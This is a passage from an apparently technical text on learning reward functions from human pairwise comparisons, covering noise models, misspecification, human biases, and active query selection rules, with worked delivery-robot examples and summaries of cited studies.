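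With a real respondent, the noise level is unknown. The researchers also put 220 comparisons about Californian housing to the language model Claude 3 Haiku. They estimated from its answers that it believed the average district population was 2,998, compared with 1,425 in the actual data. The model may believe that districts are larger than they are. But if its answers were noisier than the method assumed, the estimated distribution would be too flat, which could also raise the average because a few districts have very large populations. The comparisons covered eight features, so there were far fewer answers per feature than the method needs to be reliable without careful tuning.

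## Deviations that are not random

Under both main noisy models, errors matter less as answers accumulate. A *systematic deviation* is a departure from the assumed cost function that recurs in the same direction. More answers do not average it out and can make the learner more confident in a wrong weight.

### A cost missing from the features

Suppose every detour the learner offers takes the delivery robot past a loading dock, where it has to sound its horn. The horn annoys the user as much as a 15-second delay, but the cost function has features only for crossing the zone and for travel time. The user's weight for the zone is still 30, so they choose a detour of Δ seconds only when Δ + 15 is below 30, which means Δ must be below 15. The learner accounts only for Δ, so it estimates *w* as 15.

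When a deterministic learner always asks at the midpoint, the user has the robot cross at 50 and 25 seconds, take the detour at 12.5, cross at 18.8 and 15.6, and take the detour at 14.1 and 14.8. The learner then places *w* between 14.8 and 15.6. The answers don't contradict one another, and each is what the user really prefers.

Later, another delivery offers a 20-second detour that avoids the dock. The user prefers this detour to crossing the dock, which they consider as bad as a 30-second delay. The learner sends the robot through the dock, so every trip leaves the user worse off by the equivalent of 10 seconds.

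The noisy models fail too. A weight of 30 contradicts three of the seven answers, so a constant-error learner that assumes 85 per cent accuracy considers it 182 times less likely than a weight of 15. If the user answers the same seven queries again, the factor rises to about 33,000. A budget of two errors would also exclude the true weight. In the logistic model, the user's chance of crossing is

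1 / (1 + exp(−β(Δ + 15 − 30))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Δ − 15)))

This is the formula for a user with a weight of 15 and no dock. The model fits the answers perfectly, so no test of fit on these queries could reveal the problem. With β = 0.1 and detours of about 15 seconds, the standard error of the estimate is roughly 20/√n seconds after *n* answers. After 100 answers it is 2 seconds, and the estimate is more than seven standard errors from the true weight.

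The convergence result for the constant-error model requires the user to be right more than half the time on each pair. If only travel time and a weight of 30 determine the right answer, a user with β = 0.1 answers wrongly about a 20-second detour past the dock 62 per cent of the time. The result therefore does not guarantee convergence here, even if the answers are independent of one another.

Even with the horn added to the features, the learner can't determine the two penalties unless it offers some detours that avoid the dock. If every detour passes the dock, the answers depend only on the difference between the penalties, so a penalty of 15 for the zone and none for the horn fits them as well as 30 for the zone and 15 for the horn.

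### What a misspecified model converges to

If only some of the detours pass the dock, no single weight explains all the answers. A learner that fits the logistic model then settles on the weight whose predicted choice probabilities come closest to the observed ones. The measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. If the user picks an option with probability *q* and the model predicts *r*, the divergence for that query is

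q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r))

It is zero when the two probabilities match. The learner minimises the average over the queries it has asked, so frequently asked queries carry more weight.

If every detour takes 20 seconds and the learner uses the correct value, β = 0.1, the weight it learns depends on how many of the detours pass the dock.

| Share of detours that pass the dock | Learned weight |
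|---|---|
| 0% | 30.0 |
| 10% | 28.3 |
| 50% | 22.2 |
| 90% | 16.5 |
| 100% | 15.0 |

The user is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the choice of queries.

The constant-error model behaves differently because it fits best at the weight that contradicts the fewest answers. Suppose the detours vary evenly in length, whether or not they pass the dock, and the user always picks the option they prefer. The learner then converges on 30 if fewer than half of the detours pass the dock, and on 15 if more than half do. A missing cost that affects a minority of queries therefore doesn't change the weight the learner converges on under this model, but it always shifts the logistic estimate somewhat.

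If a deterministic learner's data contain both kinds of detour, its feasible set may end up empty, which at least shows that something is wrong.

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove the general result for the logistic model. They start from the recorded comparisons, without assuming that true scores exist. They show that fitting the model is equivalent to minimising the average divergence between the observed and predicted preference probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears. If some set of scores reproduces all the observed probabilities, the fit recovers those probabilities for the pairs in the data. Otherwise it finds the closest probabilities the model can produce.

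Pukdee and colleagues also show that such scores exist if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers are drawn independently, for example from a good text generator and a bad one. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability as a winner to its probability as a loser. They suggest that a strong violation of independence, such as a winner made by editing the loser, is a sign that the model may not fit. This sign is unreliable, because someone who compares random pairs and follows the logistic model exactly also violates independence, since whether an answer wins depends on its opponent.

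In a simulation with 16 items, the choice probabilities were altered so that no set of scores could reproduce them, while the closest scores stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores moved closer to these, with their error falling from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, because even the closest scores mispredicted the choices. When the logistic model was correct, that error fell from 6.9 to 2.8 points.

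When every detour passes the dock, the divergence is zero, which indicates no problem. But the theorem concerns choices between pairs like those in the data, and the harm occurs on a new route. Another quantity in the paper, *connectivity*, is more relevant here because it compares how much candidate score functions differ on the pairs in the data with how much they differ on the options where the learner will use them. If the zone and the horn both have free weights, the connectivity in the example is zero, because some pairs of weights give identical answers on the old routes and different answers on the new one.

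Pukdee and colleagues calculated connectivity for four public datasets of preferences between language-model answers. They trained a reward model on 10,000 pairs from each and tested all four models on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset. Accuracy was 82.2 per cent after training on UltraFeedback itself, 78.4 per cent after training on SHP, and 74.8 and 74.0 per cent after training on two datasets that emphasise safety. The safety datasets produced larger differences in score than SHP but had much lower connectivity to the test data, which fits the theory. However, four datasets are too few to establish the relationship. The correct answers also came from another reward model, so the test could not detect an error that both models shared.

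### Judging a path by its decisions

A person can also consider every relevant feature but combine them differently from the way the learner assumes. As with the car near the brick wall, they may judge a clip by its *partial return*, the reward collected during it, or by its *regret*, the shortfall from the best available behaviour. Knox and colleagues proposed regret as an alternative to partial return, which most systems assume. In terms of cost, and when actions have predictable results,

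regret of a clip = cost during the clip + lowest cost of finishing from its end − lowest cost of finishing from its start

Suppose two 10-second clips start at the same place. In one, the robot drives straight towards its destination, and in the other, directly away from it. Each clip uses 10 seconds, so under the partial return model the user is equally likely to pick either. The first clip has a regret of zero, while the second has a regret of 20 because the robot has wasted 10 seconds and needs another 10 to return. With β = 0.1, a user who judges by regret picks the first clip 88 per cent of the time.

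A learner that assumes partial return can explain this only by adding 20 seconds to the relative penalty for the second stretch of floor. The robot may then avoid that stretch even on deliveries where it lies on the best route. The learner has treated the quality of a decision as a property of the place. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error.

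The two models agree when both options are complete routes with the same start, predictable results and nothing left to do at the end. The factory system largely avoids this problem because it shows finished routes, unlike systems that show short clips, such as the one Christiano and colleagues built.

To test which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. After excluding people who seemed not to understand the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 participants. The regret model gave the recorded choices a typical probability of 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for partial return and 50 per cent for a coin toss. The regret model's advantage is small, and neither model predicted individual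 answers well.

The difference was clearer in the behaviour each model produced. With training sets of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. The researchers had selected some of the pairs to help the partial return model, and without those pairs it did worse than a policy that moved at random.

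Knox and colleagues also prove that partial return can fail even if people follow it perfectly. Adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but it can change the best behaviour. The robot should hurry to its destination if the reward for each step is −1 but never arrive if it is +1, and people would give the same answers in both cases. Under the regret model, unlimited answers about every pair always determine a reward function with the right optimal behaviour, whether or not people make errors.

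The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that people can recognise the best behaviour. The researchers deliberately made this difficult in their game, and the regret model still did better. A user who does not know the building may judge a good route to be bad, and the learner would misinterpret that answer too.

### Teaching people to fit the model

A designer who cannot find an accurate user model could try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this with the same kind of delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They showed some participants the partial return or regret of each path, trained others to calculate it, and changed only the question for a third group. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" They asked which path had better immediate outcomes to encourage judgement by partial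 return, and which path reflected better decision-making to encourage judgement by regret.

| Change | Intended basis | Participants (changed / control) | Did choices fit the intended model better? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value shown with each path | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Value shown with each path | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, it got worse |
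| Training in the same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No difference | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The last column is based on the researchers' reading of performance curves, without a statistical test, and one row gives a reason to treat it with caution. Training people in regret did not change how well their choices fitted the model in a new game, but the learned reward improved, which may be due to chance in a group of ten. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game tired the participants.

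In another row, training people in partial return made their choices fit that model much better, but the learned reward led to poorer driving. The researchers think this happened because partial return does not determine the reward. Training people to fit a model is useful only if their answers under that model contain the information needed to learn the reward.

Another experiment used a game in which tunnels sent the vehicle to a random exit. New questions did not shift choices significantly towards the intended models. One question was meant to encourage people to judge a path by how good the vehicle's prospects were at its end, but it moved choices significantly towards regret.

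All participants learned the reward function before they answered. The experiments therefore show that people can apply a given reward in a prescribed way, but do not establish whether they could do the same with their own preferences. Showing the value of each path also requires a known reward, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present that method only as a proof of concept.

Instructions can also remove information. If the robot's designer told the user to ignore the horn, the learner would correctly infer a weight of 30 for the zone. The robot would then choose the right route whenever no detour passed the dock, but it would never choose a route to spare the user the horn.

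### Choices made with limited attention

People may overlook a difference that they would care about if they noticed it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by letting the parameter β vary from pair to pair:

log odds of choosing P over Q = η + β × (reward of P − reward of Q)

Here β measures how much of the difference the person takes in, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the first option or the more familiar format. The formula draws on the theory of *rational inattention*, in which gathering information takes effort and people gather only as much as seems worthwhile. Xing treats the formula as a working assumption and does not fully derive it from that theory.

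A 50–50 split can then occur because the options are about equally good or because one is much better in a way that is hard to see. For example, one of two language model answers could be fluent but contain a subtle error. The ordinary logistic model always assigns the options about equal value in either case.

Differences in attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose route A is best, B is one unit worse and C is two units worse. People easily see what is wrong with C next to B, but tend to miss it next to A. In a version of Xing's example, they choose A over B 60 per cent of the time, A over C 60 per cent and B over C 88 per cent. The majority is right about every pair, but with equal numbers of answers to each, the best logistic fit gives scores of about 0.98 to A, 1.11 to B and 0 to C, ranking B first. B's large win over C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

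A constant-error learner would rank the routes correctly, because the order A, B, C contradicts the fewest answers. When the frequency of errors is a poor guide to the size of a preference, a model that ignores that frequency can do better than one that relies on it.

The deviation in the example can be detected from the data. Scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop. Here they are 0.4 for A over B, 2.0 for B over C and −0.4 for C over A, which add up to 2, so no scores fit. But a default that acts like a fixed bonus for certain options passes this test and still distorts the learned reward, as the horn does when every detour passes the dock. Xing also proves that if the defaults are unrestricted, the same choice probabilities are compatible with any reward, so collecting more answers of the same kind cannot identify the right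 one.

Xing looked for loops in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Xing excluded ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs. The part of the log odds that no scores could explain made up 4.2 per cent of the total squared size. Sampling error alone would produce 2.5 per cent on average, and would reach 4.2 per cent less than one time in a hundred.

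This is evidence against a single score for each language model, but the misfit is small, and the result weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. It is also weak evidence about attention, because the votes combine many people and prompts, and combining people with different rankings can produce loops even when each person's ranking is consistent.

Response times might help to separate the two causes of a 50–50 split. Xing analysed an experiment by Tavares and colleagues in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle, with the size of each difference known. A single answer contained almost no information about that size (0.0001 bits), while the response time contained 0.035 bits. Average times fell from 2.2 seconds for equally close bars to 1.4 seconds for the largest difference. These were perceptual judgements, so a preference experiment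 would have to confirm the pattern. Even then, response times might not distinguish someone who quickly overlooks a hidden flaw from someone with an easy choice.

### Biases about risk and time

Biases about risk and time can shift every answer in one direction. Suppose a detour has a one-in-ten chance of a 200-second blockage and otherwise adds no delay, so the average delay is 20 seconds. A user with a weight of 30 who treats that chance as one in five judges the detour to be as bad as a 40-second delay and lets the robot cross. A learner that uses the average delay concludes that *w* is below 20.

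A user who counts only half of any delay takes detours of up to 60 seconds, and the learner infers a weight of 60. It is impossible to tell from the choices alone whether this user underrates delays or minds the zone that much.

Researchers have studied such biases mainly through *inverse reinforcement learning*, where a person demonstrates a task and the learner infers the reward from their actions. *Human irrationality* simulates biased people for this setting by altering one part at a time of the standard planning equation, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of what follows. The resulting simulated people were short-sighted, over-optimistic, or more sensitive to losses than to gains.

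In their simplest test, each problem had ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The learner knew everything except the reward and calculated its beliefs exactly. If it assumed that a biased person was merely noisy, it could end up giving the true reward a lower probability than it had before seeing any behaviour. In one example of why this happens, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. A learner that assumes full foresight concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as valuable as the distant one.

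The learner did not need a perfect model to avoid this. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was much better than assuming noise. Modelling short-sightedness with the wrong formula also helped. These results suggest that a rough model of the main bias is worth including. However, the study used only simulated people, and the learner was told which kind of bias to expect.

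### How much accuracy the model needs

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also study demonstrations, and their two theorems depend on different assumptions. The pessimistic theorem applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any data and any assumed model, they construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model, but for whom the squared error in the weights exceeds half its largest possible value. The construction changes the person's behaviour only in very narrow ranges around the actions in the data. Real biases are unlikely to take that form, and a choice between two routes has no such ranges.

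The optimistic theorem assumes that a single set of weights fits best, and that the logarithm of each choice probability, as a function of the weights, curves downwards by at least some amount *c*. Then

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

Because the error is squared, a quarter of the divergence halves the guaranteed distance between the learned and true weights.

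The same argument works for comparisons, since each answer is also a choice with a probability. In the dock example with β = 0.1, suppose the user is repeatedly offered a 15-second detour, and the weights are limited to between 15 and 30 so that *c* is not too small. With the true weight of 30, a model without the horn predicts that the user will cross 18 per cent of the time, but they cross half the time. The divergence is 0.26, so the bound allows an error of up to 19 seconds, and the actual error is 15 seconds. The theorem holds here, but its guarantee is weak because leaving out the horn makes the user model badly wrong.

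This also reconciles Hong and Bhatia's optimism with the poor results in *Human irrationality*. Even if small modelling errors are guaranteed to cause limited harm, common biases can cause large harm if they make the model very inaccurate. For short-sightedness, Hong and Bhatia give an upper bound on the divergence, but it can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 in the model and 0.95 in the person, the bound is 320. A divergence of even 5 would mean that the model gave the person's usual behaviour an extremely low probability.

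Their experiments support the optimistic theorem. In grid worlds and a moon-landing game, the error in the inferred reward rose steadily with the divergence. They also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate all ten, then gave the learner models that mixed this program with near-optimal play. The inferred reward became more accurate as the imitation's share grew. Each increase in that share moved the model directly towards the correct one. Correcting one bias but not another may not improve the inferred reward, because the two can partly cancel.

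Hong and Bhatia set aside cases where several rewards explain the behaviour equally well, as happens when every detour passes the dock. Skalse and Abate have studied wrong models in inverse reinforcement learning further, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). A later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), considers wrong models together with rewards that behaviour cannot fully determine.

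### When a known bias helps

*Human irrationality* also argues that biased behaviour can reveal more about the reward than perfect behaviour would, if the learner models the bias correctly.

Suppose the only detour takes 120 seconds, and the learner knows that *w* is between 0 and 100. An unbiased user always lets the robot cross, so the learner gains no information about *w* from the answer. A user who counts only half of any delay treats the detour as 60 seconds, and takes it if *w* is above 60. A learner that knows about this bias can tell from one answer whether *w* is above 60.

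The study found the same effect in simulated driving, where a car had to merge into traffic and the learner had to distinguish four possible rewards. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so their behaviour provided less than 0.01 of the 2 bits needed to identify the reward. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead provided 1 bit, because they left the road to overtake when their reward placed enough weight on speed and merged otherwise.

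In the small random problems, every kind of bias except the exaggerated response to losses made behaviour more informative at one or more strengths, given enough data. The researchers selected the best strength for each kind, so this does not show that a typical person's biases would help. They also proved that in some problems a learner can infer nothing about the reward from perfect behaviour, but can infer it completely from behaviour with logistic noise if it observes the exact choice probabilities.

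The benefit depends on the user actually having the bias. Suppose the learner assumes that the user halves every delay, but the user counts delays in full and has a weight of 80. The user lets the robot cross rather than take the 120-second detour, and the learner wrongly concludes that *w* is below 60. A learner that assumed no bias would have learned nothing from that answer, but it would not have ruled out the true weight.

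## Which questions to ask and how to measure success

A learner that chooses its own questions needs a user model before it receives any answers, because it has to predict how a person would respond to each possible pair and how much it could infer from either response. Two learners with the same beliefs about the weights can therefore choose different questions if they assume different kinds of response error.

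### Even splits and near ties

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, describe a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate. The user's ideal speed is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. If the user picks whichever speed is closer to their ideal, a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second splits the range in half, and so does a choice between 2.5 and 7.5.

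Under a deterministic model, either question yields an expected one bit of information, so the model gives no reason to avoid the close pair, although hardly anyone could tell those two speeds apart. Under a constant-error model that assumes 85 per cent accuracy, either question yields an expected 0.39 bits. Under the logistic model, the expected information depends on the size of the difference between the options. If the utility of a speed is minus its distance from the ideal and β = 1, the wide pair yields an expected 0.74 bits but the close pair only 0.007, because the user would pick the better of the two close speeds at most 55 per cent of the time.

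The best pair changes again under a different noise model. Nadagouda and colleagues note that the version of their ideal-point model with a constant noise factor favours options that are far apart. Their own formula treats comparisons between very dissimilar options as unreliable too. The best question under this formula compares two options at a moderate distance on either side of the learner's current estimate, along the direction in which the learner is least certain.

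### Volume removal and information gain

To compare the selection rules, suppose the zone on the delivery robot's map has three segments, and *w* is now the penalty in seconds for each segment the robot crosses. Four routes are available.

| Segments crossed | Travel time | Cost | Best when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 seconds | 60 + 3w | below 10 |
| 2 | 70 seconds | 70 + 2w | 10 to 20 |
| 1 | 90 seconds | 90 + w | 20 to 30 |
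| 0 | 120 seconds | 120 | above 30 |

The learner starts with every *w* from 0 to 100 equally likely. As in the factory system, it pairs a new route with the current favourite, which at first is the route that avoids the zone.

*Volume removal*, the rule of Sadigh and colleagues, scores a question by how much of the learner's belief the answer would remove. Whatever the total belief loses in the update, before the learner rescales it to one, counts as removed. The learner doesn't know the answer in advance, so it counts the smaller of the two possible losses. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, write this as

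score = min(average of 1 − chance of picking P, average of 1 − chance of picking Q)

where the averages run over the learner's belief about the weights. The score cannot exceed one half, and it reaches one half whenever the learner considers both answers equally likely. For a deterministic learner, that means an even split of the feasible set.

Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with two identical options also removes the maximum amount of belief. Every user picks either option half the time, so any answer removes half of the belief. But it removes the same share from every weight, so the learner finds out nothing. The researchers think the rule works in practice only because the best question is hard to find, and the software usually stops at one that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

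Sadigh and colleagues proved that a learner that chooses the best next question each time, without planning ahead, removes at least 95 per cent as much volume as the best possible strategy if it asks about three times as many questions. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a learner can remove volume without learning anything, as it does when it asks the user to choose between two identical options.

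Calculating each question can also keep the user waiting, so Bıyık and Sadigh generate ten at a time. Because the ten highest-scoring questions would be nearly identical, one of their methods starts with a longer list and repeatedly drops the less informative of the two most similar questions.

*Information gain*, which Bıyık, Palan and colleagues propose instead, subtracts the user's uncertainty from the learner's:

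score = H(answer) − average of H(answer given w)

H is the entropy in bits, which is 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term is high when the learner cannot predict the answer, and the second is high when the answer would be uncertain even if the user's weights were known. Two identical options score 1 − 1 = 0, the lowest possible value.

In the delivery example, a deterministic learner using this rule offers the route through one segment. The user's choice shows whether *w* is above or below 30, the most even split available, and provides 0.88 bits of information. With logistic noise and β = 0.1, that question provides only 0.45 bits, while offering the route through two segments provides 0.58. The second question splits the range less evenly, at 25, but the cost difference grows twice as fast as *w* moves away from the split, so the answers are more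 reliable.

Information gain also leads to a stopping rule. Bıyık and colleagues set a threshold in bits for each question, and the learner stops when no question is expected to provide more information than its threshold. Someone still has to decide how many bits a few seconds of a user's time are worth. The learner may also use that time to gather information that doesn't affect the robot's route. In the example, the best route is the same whether *w* is 50 or 90.

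### Region removal and maximum regret

Wilde and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with a rule that counts equivalence regions (sets of weights with the same best route) instead of weights. The learner first calculates *r*, its predicted chance that the user picks P. It multiplies each region's probability by the same factor as in the constant-error update (*p*, 1 − *p* or one half) and adds up the results. The expected share of belief that the answer removes is then

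score = 1 − r² − (1 − r)²

This is highest when *r* is one half, so the rule still favors an even split, but now between regions. Each option is the best route for some region, and those two regions always lie on opposite sides of the cut, so no question can cut through every region. Such a question would reach the maximum but teach the learner nothing.

In the example, weights above 30 make up 70 per cent of the range but only one of the four regions. If the learner considers the four regions equally likely, it offers the route through all three segments, because the boundary at *w* = 20 leaves two regions on each side. Whether this improves on volume removal depends on how users' weights are distributed. If all weights from 0 to 100 are equally common, 70 per cent of users want the robot to avoid the zone, but the learner initially gives that region a probability of only one quarter.

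Two regions can also have best routes that suit the user almost equally well, in which case it hardly matters which one the learner picks. In 2020 Wilde and colleagues proposed scoring questions by how costly a wrong conclusion would be. Let P be the best route for weights w_P and Q the best route for weights w_Q, and let b be the learner's belief in each set of weights. The *maximum regret* rule chooses the pair with the highest

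score = b(w_P) × b(w_Q) × [c(P, w_Q)/c(Q, w_Q) + c(Q, w_P)/c(P, w_P)]

The first ratio compares the cost of P with that of Q for a user with weights w_Q, and the second does the reverse. The beliefs keep the learner from asking about routes that earlier answers have made unlikely. For a deterministic user, both sets of weights only have to be feasible. Minimax regret is the rule for choosing an option while many weights are still possible. It uses the difference in cost rather than the ratio, and it selects a recommendation rather than a question.

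For a user with *w* = 100, the route through three segments has a cost of 360, three times that of avoiding the zone. For a user with *w* = 0, avoiding the zone has a cost of 120 instead of 60, or twice as much. The two ratios, 3 and 2, add up to 5, the highest total for any pair of routes in the example.

The table gives each rule's score for the three possible first questions. Volume removal and information gain use the logistic model with β = 0.1, and region removal assumes 85 per cent accuracy. The regret column leaves out the beliefs, which are equal at the start.

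| Route offered as the alternative | Volume removal | Information gain | Region removal | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through one segment | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 2.7 |
| Through two segments | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 3.6 |
| Through three segments | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 5.0 |

Volume removal selects the first question, information gain selects the second, and the other two rules select the third. A user with a weight of 30 per segment values both options in the first question equally. With β = 0.1, the same user answers the second question correctly 73 per cent of the time and the third 95 per cent of the time. But no question is easy for everyone. For example, a user with a weight of 20 would be undecided on the third.

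Maximum regret also depends on the limits the designer sets on the weights. If *w* could be as high as 200, the top score would rise from 5 to 7.5, even if no user had a weight that high.

### Comparisons of volume removal with its rivals

Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal and information gain with real people. Fifteen participants used simulations of driving and of a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and 12 worked with a Fetch robot, a mobile robot with an arm. Participants first ranked the features, a step meant to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions in each task, half chosen by each rule. The questions came in random order, and participants did not know which rule had chosen each one.

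Participants rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. Volume removal produced several questions whose options they couldn't tell apart, and the difference between the rules was statistically significant in the two simulations. At the end of each simulation, participants compared the behaviours learned from each set of answers and preferred the one from information gain. This preference is stronger evidence than an ease rating alone because it concerns what the robot would do. However, the study is small, and the prior ranking may have made participants more consistent than ordinary users.

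In simulations with 100 random users per task, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal in all four tasks. Adding an "about equal" answer helped volume removal, since identical options no longer reach its maximum score, but information gain was still faster.

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that, under their assumptions, a robot that uses both demonstrations and comparisons should collect the demonstrations first. It can then use comparisons to ask about whatever the demonstrations left unclear.

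Wilde and colleagues' 2019 comparison of region removal and volume removal used only simulated users, which followed the logistic model and answered about 90 per cent of queries correctly. The researchers ran 180 trials of 30 queries each. They used three sets of factory rules drawn up by real people, two delivery tasks per set and three sets of hidden weights, and repeated each combination ten times.

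Region removal converged in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 40 per cent for volume removal. With region removal, the median belief in the correct region passed 50 per cent at query 17 and 90 per cent after query 21. With volume removal, it was still below 20 per cent after 30 queries. Most trials ended with either a very high or a very low belief. In the hard trials, the learner took a long time to show the user the best route, but once it did, its belief in that route rose quickly.

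The researchers then simulated users with a constant error rate. When these users erred in 20 per cent of answers, the rates fell to 42 and 20 per cent. The result for a 10 per cent error rate is unclear, because the paper says both rules did worse than in the first experiment but reports higher figures, of 80 per cent and just under 45 per cent.

Region removal had two advantages in this comparison. First, the researchers measured success by the learner's belief in the correct region, which is closely related to what region removal is designed to change. Second, they adapted volume removal to their setting by limiting it to a sampled list of routes and always keeping the current favourite as one option, whereas the original rule could construct both options freely.

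### Weight error and path error

Researchers have judged learning by how close the learned weights are to the true ones, and by how well the resulting behaviour serves the user. Wilde and colleagues' 2020 paper defines a measure of each. If **w** is the list of learned weights and **w*** the list of true ones,

weight error = ½ × (1 − **w** · **w*** / (|**w**| |**w***|))

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which Sadigh and colleagues had already used as a measure of alignment. The weight error is 0 if the lists point in the same direction, ½ if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. The *path error* compares the learned route P with the user's best route P*, both at the user's true weights:

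path error = c(P, **w***) / c(P*, **w***) − 1

In the earlier case, the learner estimates a weight of 50 for the robot's original single zone, but the true weight is 30. If crossing takes 60 seconds and the detour takes 40 seconds longer, the robot takes the detour. The true cost of the detour is 100 and that of crossing is 90, so the path error is 11 per cent. If the detour adds less than 30 seconds or more than 50, the robot makes the right choice and the path error is zero.

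The weight error depends on the units but not on the detour. With costs in seconds, the true weights are 30 for the zone and 1 for a unit of time, the estimated weights are 50 and 1, and the weight error is 0.00004. With costs in minutes, the same mistake gives a weight error of 0.013, about 300 times as large. The path error is the same in either unit.

Wilde and colleagues found a similar gap between weights and behaviour in a driving simulation. They drew 3,000 random sets of weights and calculated the weight error and path error for each. The weight errors spread evenly over their range, while the path errors fell into a few clusters, even though the car's movements could vary continuously.

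Both measures require the true weights, so researchers can calculate them only for simulated users or for people who have agreed to follow a given cost function. With ordinary users, they need another test, such as asking people which of two learned behaviours they prefer.

### Maximum regret against information gain

In 2020, Wilde and colleagues compared maximum regret with information gain on three simulated tasks. The first was a driving task from the earlier study, with four features. The second added features such as acceleration and the minimum distance to the other car. In the third, a mobile robot crossed a map with 18 areas that a user had marked as desirable or undesirable, which gave 19 features including travel time. The learner that used maximum regret assumed a constant accuracy of 0.85, but the simulated users followed the logistic model. Each trial lasted ten queries.

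| Task | Mean chance of a correct answer: regret / information gain | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0.94 / 0.84 | Similar overall; regret ahead from query 2 to 8, information gain slightly ahead at the end |
| Extended driving | 0.96 / 0.92 | Regret close to zero by query 8; information gain made little progress after query 6 |
| Mobile robot | 0.99 / 0.99 | Regret converged in nearly all trials after 5 queries; information gain still averaged about 0.15 at query 8 |

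Maximum regret's score has no term for the user's uncertainty, but it favours pairs that differ a lot in cost, so it led to more correct answers in both driving tasks.

In the first driving task, information gain reached a lower weight error than maximum regret, but the car behaved about equally well with either rule. In the mobile-robot task, the weight errors were equally poor, but maximum regret produced much better routes. A researcher who measured only the weights would have preferred information gain in the driving task and seen no difference in the mobile-robot task.

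In the driving tasks, the two rules selected questions from different sets. Maximum regret used pairs of 200 routes, each the best for some weights, while information gain used 500,000 pairs of random routes. Wilde and colleagues report that the results did not change when information gain also used the best routes. The simulated users are a more serious limitation. Their weights were drawn at random, so some of them wanted the car not to follow the road. The simulated users also made no systematic errors, and Wilde and colleagues call for a user study to test whether the method is practical.

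*APReL* (2021), a software library for active preference learning, has since made regret-based selection available as a benchmark for such comparisons. Nadagouda and colleagues tested their 2026 version of information gain on synthetic data, a simulated robot, and one person's recorded preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. On the summaries, a faster approximate search predicted the person's choices about as well as a search through all available pairs. The faster search makes the method more practical, but recorded answers cannot show whether people would find the chosen questions easier to answer.

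### Predicting behaviour in new situations

The path error depends on the task, so a low error on one route might be a poor predictor of the error on another. Wilde and colleagues tested this by drawing 40 random sets of true weights for the driving task and generating 200 estimates of each. They calculated both errors in the original scenario, then the path error in five new scenarios where the other car started from a different position.

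The original path error predicted the path error in the new scenarios well, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with only 0.28 for the weight error. In the extended driving task, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. When the weight error was below 0.01, the car also behaved optimally in the new scenarios, but above that level the results varied widely. Accurate weights are therefore sufficient for good behaviour, but few learners reach that accuracy in ten queries.

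In the mobile-robot task, neither error predicted the robot's performance on deliveries with a different start and goal. The driving features, such as speed and distance to the other car, matter in every scenario, so an estimate that trades them off well in one will usually do so in another. Each mobile-robot feature, however, concerns one area of the map. A user's choices between routes through the loading dock give no information about how much they mind the robot passing the break room, and neither does a path error of zero near the dock. With such features, a learner has to ask about several deliveries, as the factory system did in its user study, and a researcher has to measure the path error on deliveries that the questions did not cover.

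## Whether stated weights or choices should count as the objective

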